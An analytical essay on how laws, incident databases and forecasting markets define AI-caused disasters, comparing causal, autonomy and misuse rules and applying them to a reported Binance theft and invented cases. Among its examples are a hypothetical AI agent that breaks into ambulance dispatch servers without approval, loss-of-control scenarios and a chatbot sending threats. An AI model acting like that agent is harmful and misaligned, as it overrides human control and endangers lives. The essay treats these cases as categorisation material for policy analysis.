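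Neither text gives a number for "likelihood". If investigators thought there was a one-in-three chance that a hospital's triage system contributed to a death, a family suing on that evidence alone would normally lose, but the provider might still have to report. It makes sense to require less proof for a report than for a judgment, because a report only starts an investigation.

The word "indirectly" seems to cover cases where a person acts between the system's output and the harm. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a compliance company's reading of the Act, gives the example of a system whose wrong medical analysis leads a doctor to make a harmful decision. On that reading, the incident counts even though the doctor made the final decision, and the water engineer's chatbot would also meet the causal test.

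It is less certain that deliberate misuse counts as an incident. The Commission's draft defines a malfunction partly by whether a system performs as its provider promised, for its intended purpose and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Its examples are misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior, none of which occurs when a system works perfectly for a criminal. The draft also warns against drawing a strict distinction between an incident and a malfunction, so such a case could still count, but a provider could justify not reporting it by arguing that the system did not malfunction.

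Article 73 was scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026. Its practical effect in December 2026 is less clear, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little effect where those rules don't yet apply.

The EU's rule is based on how a system is used, but developers of the most advanced models have a separate rule that depends on sophistication. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the Commission's draft doesn't address this separate rule. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

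### What the databases accept

The people who run public databases don't have to decide who owes a report, so their rules are looser. The AI Incident Database once described an incident as a situation in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused" harm. It now requires only an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". Paeth and colleagues, who edit the database, explain that requiring causation is a problem because sometimes nobody can find out whether the harm would have happened without the system. A driverless car that runs a red light and hits nothing gets an entry, and so does a deepfake that works exactly as its maker intended, because misuse counts even without a technical failure.

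A single entry in the database can cover harm to many people. The Dutch benefits scandal is one incident, although Paeth and colleagues note that one could count the harm to each family separately, which would produce tens of thousands of entries. Changes in the number of incidents from year to year therefore partly reflect how editors group harms.

The AIAAIC repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is broader still. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". Because it includes algorithms and automation, it doesn't have to settle what counts as AI. MCAS belongs in such a collection whether or not it inferred anything, and so would the hospital attack if the attacker had ranked the staff with an analyst's two-line points system. But a total from this repository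 doesn't show how much harm came from AI in particular.

The framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which annotators have applied to part of the AI Incident Database, is stricter about the causal link. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an incident qualifies only if some entity suffered or risked harm, and that harm can be "directly linked" to the effects of what an AI system did. The annotators also record one of three levels of autonomy, but a low level doesn't disqualify an incident.

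This stricter definition excludes roughly a third of the annotated incidents, judging by the charts of the sectors where they happened. The annotated incidents have 268 sector labels in total, and those that meet CSET's definition have 174, or 65%. In transportation, 21 of 28 labels belong to incidents that meet the definition, but in education only 6 of 15 do. These are not exact counts of incidents, because an incident may have more than one sector label. The requirement for a causal link doesn't account for the whole difference, because the definition also excludes incidents where the system wasn't AI or nobody was harmed.

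The largest collection so far is the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC), which Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues built for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) to compare incidents with what companies tell investors. It merges records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's incident monitor into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

About two thirds of the incidents, 6,129, came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories automatically. To filter these, the researchers had a language model read a summary of each event that the other two databases didn't cover. It kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system's development, use or malfunction was "part of how the harm came about". Spyware, ordinary malware and generic IT failures did not qualify unless, according to the summary, AI was part of how they worked.

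This rule separates AI from other software well without requiring sophistication. It excludes a virus that encrypts hospital files by following fixed instructions, but includes one that uses even a small learned model to choose its targets. However, the outcome depends heavily on what journalists write. The hospital attack would get into DISC if they wrote that "hackers used a machine-learning model to choose whom to email", but not if they wrote only that "hackers sent deceptive emails". The rule also doesn't apply to events that editors of the other two databases had already accepted, so MCAS would not have to pass it.

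Misuse makes up a large part of these records. In DISC, 3,828 incidents, or 43%, fall under malicious actors and misuse. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, puts the share at 35% overall but 57% among incidents reported in 2025, and most of these are frauds, scams or manipulation of particular people. According to MIT's *Timeline sub domains*, the proportion of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Both sources depend on press coverage, and deepfake scams attract it, so the true shares may be lower. Even so, a database that excluded harm directed by people would lose a large and apparently growing part of its contents.

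Allmendinger and colleagues coded each of the 9,001 incidents for autonomy, using the OECD's four levels, and for technique, such as deep learning or a statistical method. They publish the labels with the data but report no totals for either, so DISC does not yet provide a count of the incidents that would meet an autonomy or sophistication condition.

The coding rules affect these counts. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, so a chatbot that sends its user a threatening message gets the highest level of autonomy, because nobody else reviewed the message first. Most people who write an autonomy condition have something more like the ambulance agent in mind. The technique labels are likely to undercount simple models, because coders had to enter "unknown" for a scoring or recognition system if the reports didn't say how it worked, and reports often don't. Two language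 models did most of the coding. One agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents, but the main agreement figures between the two models don't cover autonomy or technique.

| Rule | AI system | Link to the harm | Human role | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | General-purpose, over 10^26 operations | Materially contributes | Any for help with weapons; no meaningful oversight for cyberattacks and crimes | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion; one injury for loss of control or stolen weights; none for deception |
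| First version of the RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Causes or materially enables | As above, plus three conditions if a person inflicts the harm | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion; none for incidents that show increased risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or derived from such a model | Causes or materially enables | Any for weapons and for precise instructions for cyberattacks; limited oversight for other crimes | Mass casualties or $500 million |
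| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Any size, if its use is high-risk | Leads to, directly or indirectly; a reasonable likelihood is enough | Any, though deliberate misuse is unclear | One death or serious harm to health, or serious harm of other kinds |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Implicated | Any | Alleged harm or near harm |
| AIAAIC | Any, including algorithms and automation | Causes or potentially causes | Any | Potential harm |
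| CSET | Any | Directly linked to the system's behavior | Any, but recorded | Potential harm |
| DISC | Any, but not ordinary malware | Part of how the harm came about | Any, but recorded | Harm that occurred |

### Why a duty can be narrower than a record

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, starting with the policy goal. Different goals explain much of the gap between the first and last rows of the table.

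A company has to know whether a duty applies to it before anything goes wrong. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how easily it can tell, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on at least the first two criteria. "Any AI system that contributed to a disaster" does badly on all three because nobody can know in advance which systems those will be, and the marketing firm, for example, could not have written a safety plan for a hospital attack it never imagined.

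Mistakes also have more serious consequences under a legal duty to report. In New York, failing to report an incident can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, whereas a mistaken database entry wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time. For a database, leaving out an event is the more serious error, because nobody can learn from an event that isn't recorded. It therefore makes sense for legislators to exclude doubtful cases and for database editors to include them.

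The compute threshold in California's SB 53 determines which developers must do the required paperwork, and is not evidence that only frontier models can cause disasters. The legislature wrote in its findings that it aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could then need further legislation. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models.

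This defense justifies limiting which developers are covered better than it justifies limiting what they must report. Once a developer has a team that handles incidents, reporting one more kind of incident adds little to its costs. If a frontier chatbot's wrong answer killed 200 people in one town, the developer would know the model involved, could probably fix the fault, and would be the best source of information for everyone else. A rule that covered this case would not bring the state many reports of ordinary chatbot errors, because the threshold of 50 people would still apply. The burden on small companies is irrelevant to this case, and it is hard to see what else would justify excluding it.

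Companies are also unlikely to report incidents unless a rule requires it. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company itself reported only 33, or 1.7%. Those filings are for investors, and one incident rarely matters to the finances of a company like Alphabet, so the figure doesn't prove that companies would ignore a request from a safety regulator. It does suggest that when no rule requires a report, the public will mostly learn of incidents from journalists.

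From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The summary won't necessarily include every AI disaster in the state. If all four hypothetical cases happened in California in one year, and the ambulance agent ran on a model just under the compute threshold, 800 people would be dead and the office could correctly report zero incidents.

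## What a narrow definition misses and a broad one lets in

Whoever settles a forecasting question can rarely spend years investigating a doubtful case, as a regulator can, or mark it "maybe", as a database editor can, because people have bet on the answer and are waiting for the result. Bettors' arguments about hypothetical cases have produced some very detailed rules about which disasters count as AI-caused.

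### Eterevsky's rule

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of its probability. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a question by Oleg Eterevsky about a single event with $1 billion in damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. Most stock market losses don't count. The AI system has to meet three conditions:

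- The event was a direct consequence of the system's decisions, actions or output, and would not have happened without the system.
- The system was "sufficiently advanced". Simple models with a narrow purpose, such as reading printed text or recognizing speech, don't count, and neither do ordinary software bugs.
- The system was more than a tool. A smear campaign that people start but an AI largely runs would count, but not one in which people use AI as they would use Photoshop.

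The rule therefore has a but-for test, a sophistication condition and something close to a requirement that the AI plan the disaster itself. One user asked whether a disaster would count if somebody told an AI to cause it. Eterevsky replied that it would if the person only gave the order and the AI did the planning, but not if the AI was a "research assistant" without overall control.

Eterevsky also considered terrorists who build a bomb with ChatGPT's help. The attack would count if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion possible, but not if the terrorists built a normal bomb, which they could have built from a manual.

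This is a reasonable instinct about uplift, but it doesn't fit the rest of the rule very well. A chatbot that invents a bomb is still a research assistant, and the terrorists still plan the attack, so by Eterevsky's other reply the new bomb would not count either. Novelty is also a poor measure of how much the chatbot helped. A beginner who can't follow the manual might manage to build an ordinary bomb only because a chatbot answered questions and corrected mistakes.

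### Rules in other questions

A Manifold user called Scrooge McDuck wrote a series of questions about AI disasters before 2040, with death tolls from 100 to a billion. One of them, *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, defines its terms almost word by word. The AI must be the main cause and must have relied on artificial intelligence for its decisions, but it doesn't have to be advanced. It must also have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgment. An AI that correctly follows an authorized person's orders doesn't count, so an army's AI weapons wouldn't count if they killed the people that commanders told them to kill. A criminal presumably has no such authority, so an agent that attacked a hospital on a criminal's orders might count.

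Another user asked about a pandemic started by a pathogen that a laboratory had designed with AI. Scrooge McDuck was undecided but listed three considerations. The pandemic would be less of an AI disaster if the laboratory's staff had made an obvious blunder or if the laboratory had a poor safety record. It would be more of one if the AI's contribution explained why the pathogen was so infectious and deadly.

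The gap matters most for the largest death tolls. On April 15, 2025, prices implied a 78% chance of an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths before 2040, 29% for 100,000 deaths and 16% for 100 million. A pandemic is one of the few ways a single source could kill 100 million people, so anyone who bet on the 100 million question was betting partly on a decision that Scrooge McDuck had not made yet.

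Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, raised the same problem in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He thought this would most likely happen through somebody using an AI short of superintelligence to build a pandemic, and asked, "Would that even count?"

Manifold's broader question, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, takes its definition of loss of life from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks. It covers the "use or misuse" of an AI system, as long as an official report or a major news organization states that it was "a primary cause". The AI must have taken a direct part, for example by controlling a vehicle or telling operators that it was safe to proceed. On February 1, 2026, the market probability was 73%.

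The question's creator later decided that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars can add up over the years, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers. Suppose the cars kill 1,000 people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed 5,000. The question would then settle as yes, although replacing the drivers saved 4,000 lives. That count is useful for working out who should compensate the 1,000 families, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to allow the cars.

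Metaculus's malfunction question, which sets a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032, doesn't require the AI to be sophisticated, but it seems to leave out AI that works properly for a criminal. Another Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), uses a but-for test. It counts only events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. Forecasters gave this outcome a 2% probability on October 29, 2025.

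Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks the much vaguer question of whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". In March 2025 the combined forecast was 30%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 10% to 67%. Some of that spread could come from disagreement about what the phrase covers.

We can't tell from these forecasts how much a stricter definition lowers the estimated probability. On October 21, 2025, Metaculus's malfunction question was at 80%. Nine days later, Eterevsky's question, which has almost the same threshold but requires an advanced model, was at 71% for an event by the end of 2030. The Metaculus question runs a year longer, and Eterevsky's prices rose by 8 or 9 points for each extra year at the end of the decade, so the extra year could account for the whole difference. All these forecasts also predate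 the largest theft on record, which is a good test of the rules.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the company's own account:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer worked with.
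2. In September, they offered a second engineer interviews at a company that didn't exist. The engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

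The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving a loss of more than $3 billion.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that what was new in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers' (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Apart from the step on October 20, the attackers used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and stolen credentials, and Segal said "none of it required a model".

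By the third step, the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer, and hackers were moving between computers on company networks long before they had AI. If the attackers could have reached the two developers another way, the AI tool was convenient but not a but-for cause. If the tool had access that the engineer's account lacked, the theft might have stopped there without the tool.

The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, gives AI a much larger role than the article does. Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain instructions. The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing other software. AI was the reason for the download, but the malware could have arrived the same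 way if the engineer had wanted a calendar app.

The table applies the rules to the theft and the four invented cases. It leaves out the size and type of harm so that a question about 1,000 deaths can be compared with one about $1 billion.

| Rule | Controller | Chatbot | Scoring model | Agent | Binance's AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eterevsky | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Scrooge McDuck | Unclear | Probably | No | Yes | Probably not |
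| MIT wording | Unclear | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
| Malfunction | Unclear | Probably | No | Yes | Probably not |
| But-for | Unclear | Probably | Depends on the number of emails | Yes | Unclear |
| OECD definition | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |

Only the agent that broke into the ambulance dispatch servers qualifies under every rule. The valve controller is unclear under four of them because its sensor was drifting. Someone could call the sensor the main cause, or point out that an ordinary controller would have opened the same valve given the same reading. The chatbot is unclear under Eterevsky's rule because the engineer read its answer and then set the pumps. A reply on the question's page expresses hesitation about blaming AI for a bug in code that a person has reviewed and submitted, but the rule also counts harm that follows directly from an AI's output.

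Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* is closer to the Binance case than any of these questions. It covers $1 billion in damage from an agent that a company's own staff activated, and its price was 21% on April 19, 2026. It excludes agents that hackers deploy and requires that the agent, not a person, take the harmful action. The thieves repurposed Binance's tool and then ran the final script with stolen credentials, so the theft probably fails on both counts. A trader who had bet on yes because companies were giving AI tools too much access would have lost despite being right about the danger.

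### What narrow rules leave out

Narrow rules often exclude misuse entirely. Manifold's market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* covers damage of more than $100 million during 2026 and stood at 25% on May 9 of that year. It resolves to no if the damage comes from human misuse or if the system was working as designed. The Binance theft was more than sixty times the threshold but would not count, because thieves directed the tool. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, which has a threshold of 500 deaths, excludes terrorist attacks and any case in which AI was only a contributing factor.

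These exclusions remove some of what forecasters expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, ranking it alongside transport accidents. A definition that leaves out misuse would exclude AI used as a weapon and probably a good part of the cyberattacks.

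Someone who wants to know only about accidents or loss of control can reasonably ask only about those, but it is misleading to quote the answer as the chance of an AI disaster.

Narrow rules can also exclude disasters that people saw coming. Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which asks about at least a million deaths, requires that the operators could not reasonably have predicted the AI's actions. If they knew of the risk and ignored it, the deaths don't count. AI companies now publish long reports on how their models might misbehave, so deaths caused by behavior described in those reports could be excluded. By contrast, Eterevsky calls it "a clear YES" if an AI causes a disaster after people fail to check on it as their contract requires.

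Applying a narrow rule also requires finding out who decided what. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a question written by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, makes the answer depend on who is legally or morally at fault. If a bridge designed by an AI collapses, the collapse counts against the AI if nobody reviewed the design, but an engineer who reviewed it and signed off is at fault instead. A signature is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the engineer spent a month on the review or twenty seconds.

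Other rules depend on who had the idea for the action that caused the disaster. A question on Manifold asks which company would be most to blame if an AI system were responsible for the deaths of at least 5,000 Americans. A user asked whether Anthropic would be responsible if someone replaced a nuclear reactor's control program with Anthropic's coding agent and the reactor melted down. Nuño Sempere, who created the question, thought the company probably wouldn't be responsible, but probably would be if the AI had suggested the replacement. Investigators would need the conversation in which the idea first came up, and they might find that the person and the AI had developed it together over several days.

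Such evidence is scarce even after a careful investigation. Binance found that the fake recruiter had won the second engineer's trust with a social media account full of personal photos and videos. Landymore notes that Binance's report leaves it unclear whether AI made them. Whether the attackers had AI of their own matters for a rule about how much of an attack AI ran, but only the attackers know for certain.

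Some rules depend on whom people currently blame instead of on evidence. On Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable agentic deaths from AI*, Rob Bensinger asked whether 100 deaths from errors by AI medical assistants would count. The question's creator first said no, because people currently take responsibility for such errors. If courts or hospitals began to blame the software instead, the count would rise even if the assistants made no more mistakes.

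What counts as "sufficiently advanced" changes over time, and Eterevsky's examples of what is too simple don't help much. By 2025, general chatbots commonly read text in photographs and transcribed speech. If one of them misread a dose on a photographed label and killed 100 people, the task would be among the examples that don't count, but the model would be nothing like the simple systems Eterevsky had in mind.

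### What broad rules let in

Broad rules avoid most of these difficulties but can count almost anything. The OECD's incident monitor includes a theft involving Coldcard, a bitcoin storage device made by the Canadian company Coinkite. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), Coinkite used AI tools to review the device's software, and the tools missed a flaw in how two parts of it interacted. Thieves later used the flaw to steal over $100 million. The monitor's AI-written explanation cites the AI's role in the review.

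But the entry faults the AI only for failing to find the flaw. Without the AI review, the flaw would still have been there and the thieves could still have used it. The AI made a difference only if Coinkite would otherwise have paid for a review by people who would have noticed the flaw, or if the AI's approval led someone to skip another check. Either is possible. But if missing a flaw is enough to make a theft an AI incident, more and more thefts through software flaws will count as AI incidents as more companies use AI to check their code.

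Another entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), combines several thefts and attributes more than $600 million in stolen cryptocurrency to AI-enabled attacks. It lists deepfakes, automated scanning for weaknesses and help with deceiving employees. These uses of AI can be anywhere from irrelevant to essential to a theft, and the total doesn't separate thefts that depended on AI from those that would have happened without it.

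Routine use of AI also makes trends misleading. Suppose there are 100 large thefts a year, and AI never makes a theft more likely or more profitable. In the first year, the thieves use a chatbot in 10 of the thefts, perhaps to correct the grammar of an email. Three years later, they use one in 90. A broad count of AI-assisted thefts rises ninefold, while the number of thefts and the amount stolen stay the same.

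Something like this may have happened with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes a report from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security that claimed, based on more than 2,800 incidents, that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-enabled. Several prominent security researchers rejected the claim, and the publishers temporarily withdrew the report.

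A broad definition could also inflate AI's share of the risk in forecasts of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, assuming rapid AI progress. Some respondents who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main dangers that don't involve AI as substantial risks in their own right. If involvement alone made AI a cause, the first group's argument would push AI's share toward 100%, even if AI hadn't made catastrophe any more likely.

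A broad rule also requires judgment. Sempere accepts any kind of AI system, but excluded deaths from insurers' automated refusals to pay for care because they build up slowly and are not discrete enough. Sempere also agreed that a sharp rise in suicides would count if academic studies and journalists linked it to AI, even without any single event. Both cases involve many separate deaths over a long period, and it isn't obvious why only one qualifies.

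Sometimes one qualifying phrase is enough to keep trivial cases out. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked about attacks before 2025 that used large language models "in some important way", and it settled as no. Attackers were already using AI by then, as the count of attacks by autonomy showed, but the people who settled the question evidently didn't find a major attack in which a language model was important. The word "important" worked because there was no close case in 2024. The Binance theft would have been much harder to settle.

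### Lawson on AI panic

Loose definitions also affect public argument. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026), Sean Lawson, who has studied the American debate about cybersecurity, examines an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus. He shows how the article combined reports of AI agents accessing bank accounts, cyberattacks in Japan that may have used Chinese models, deepfakes, and an attack on supermarket refrigeration in France that "may have been facilitated by agents".

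Lawson identifies several tactics in the article. Conflation is grouping different threats so that they look like one large threat. Strategic ambiguity is leaving readers to fill in what the writer hasn't shown, and Lawson thinks the words "may have been" do this. Appropriation is using fear from an event that didn't involve AI to warn people about AI. Experts told *Politico* that the refrigeration hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices that were needlessly exposed to the internet. The page Marcus linked to as support didn't mention AI agents.

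The criticism of the refrigeration claim seems right. If any use of AI makes an attack AI-related, a writer can say without evidence that nearly any attack "may" be AI-related until investigators report. But Lawson's objection to conflation applies to broad lists only when they are unsorted. A list that recorded what AI did in each attack, and the evidence for it, would leave readers much less to guess. Marcus also argued that regulation should cover more than the most advanced models. That could be true even if the refrigerators are a bad example, since simple models have contributed to serious harm elsewhere.

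A week after Lawson's article, the Binance theft prompted more warnings about AI. On October 30, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signaled a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance did not publish its account until November 3. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) also predicted that AI would soon make such thefts worse. Both predictions may prove right. AI did turn out to have played a part in the theft, but nobody could have inferred from the early headlines that the AI belonged to Binance.

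### A minimum contribution

The simplest way to narrow a broad rule is to require that AI made at least a certain amount of difference. The MIT wording does this with the phrase "a primary cause", and Eterevsky's example of a new type of bomb is another attempt. A rule could also set a numerical threshold, for instance by requiring that AI account for more than half of the attackers' chance of success.

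A numerical minimum makes the rule clearer but not much easier to apply. Suppose that from the first compromised computer, the Binance attackers had a 90% chance of reaching the two developers with the AI tool. If their chance without it was 60%, the tool accounts for a third of the chance of success and the theft is excluded. If it was 20%, the tool accounts for 78% and the theft is included. Binance's engineers might be able to choose between those figures, but outsiders would be guessing. Still, a minimum would exclude the email whose grammar a chatbot corrected, even without precise figures.

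Another user asked Eterevsky to settle ambiguous cases at a percentage instead of canceling the bets. Manifold users lose any profit they have made on a question if it is canceled, so the request was partly about fairness. Eterevsky was willing to consider 50% for a borderline case but found finer percentages "a bit too subjective". The phrase "sufficiently advanced" is also subjective, and a percentage at least shows how doubtful the judge was. A panel could also take the median of its members' judgments.

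The bigger drawback is that percentages make prices ambiguous. A price of 40% could mean a 40% chance of a disaster that AI clearly caused, or that traders are certain of a disaster that the judge will settle at 40%. A government would prepare differently for each. It would be better to ask two yes-or-no questions, whether AI took part and whether the harm would probably have happened anyway.

### Caused, enabled and involved

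Many writers already distinguish harm that AI caused from harm that it enabled. An event could be labeled "caused" if the harm came from an AI system's own action or mistake and nobody intended it, and "enabled" if a person intended the harm and probably would have failed without the AI system. A third label, "involved", would cover any other use.

By these definitions, the controller, the chatbot and the agent caused their disasters. The scoring model enabled the hospital attack if the security team blocked the attacker after ten emails, but it was only involved if the attacker could send 500. Binance's AI tool was involved, and someone may later show that it enabled the theft. With these labels, we can record the hospital attack without suggesting that the software carried it out alone.

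The labels "caused" and "enabled" have two weaknesses. Readers may take "enabled" to mean that the AI system was not a cause, even though something that made the difference is a cause by the usual causal tests. Calling the first group "unintended" instead of "caused" would help. "Enabled" also covers both a criminal's use of a list of scores and a criminal's order to an agent that then plans and runs the entire attack, although those cases call for different precautions.

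### Separate fields for each property

A record can avoid this by using separate fields for autonomy, sophistication and uplift. It also needs a field for intent, to separate misuse from accidents. Uplift makes sense only for attacks, so for accidents the corresponding field has to show how the AI system compares with whatever people would have used instead.

| Event | Autonomy | Sophistication | Who intended harm | Difference the AI made |
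|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Acted without approval, planned nothing | Low | Nobody | Perhaps none, if an ordinary controller would have opened the same valve |
| Chatbot | A person acted on its answer | High | Nobody | Probably large, if the engineer would otherwise have looked up the dose |
| Scoring model | A person acted on its scores | Low | The attacker | Large with ten emails, almost none with 500 |
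| Agent | Acted and planned without approval | High | Nobody | Large |
| Binance's AI tool | Depends on how much it worked out for itself | Depends on the model behind it | The thieves | Depends on whether they had another way in |

A researcher studying loss of control can select the events in which the system planned and acted without approval and nobody intended harm, which leaves only the agent. An insurer can ignore the first two fields. Someone studying crime can select the events in which harm was intended and compare how often they occur with how often similar crimes occur without AI. This would show whether thefts increased overall or only those that used AI.

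The sophistication field should give the model's name, release date and scores on named tests, rather than the word "advanced". Readers in 2030 can then apply their own standard of sophistication to a theft from 2026. For a system as simple as the scoring model, a sentence describing the technique would be enough.

Forecasters can split their questions in a similar way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophe by its size, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Experts assessed 24 risks separately and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Human misuse is a separate category, so the experts didn't have to decide first whether it counts as AI-caused. But the category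 for dangerous AI capabilities, which include the ability to help develop weapons, overlaps with the one for people using AI to develop weapons. An engineered pandemic could belong to both, so forecasters can't simply add up the probabilities.

Separate fields take more work to fill in than a single label, and many would stay empty. News reports often omit the technique, and the difference that AI made is even harder to establish. An empty field is still more informative than a yes or no based on the same incomplete information, because it shows what is missing. For the Binance theft, three of the four fields would be provisional today, and an investigator with the AI tool's logs could probably fill in two of them.
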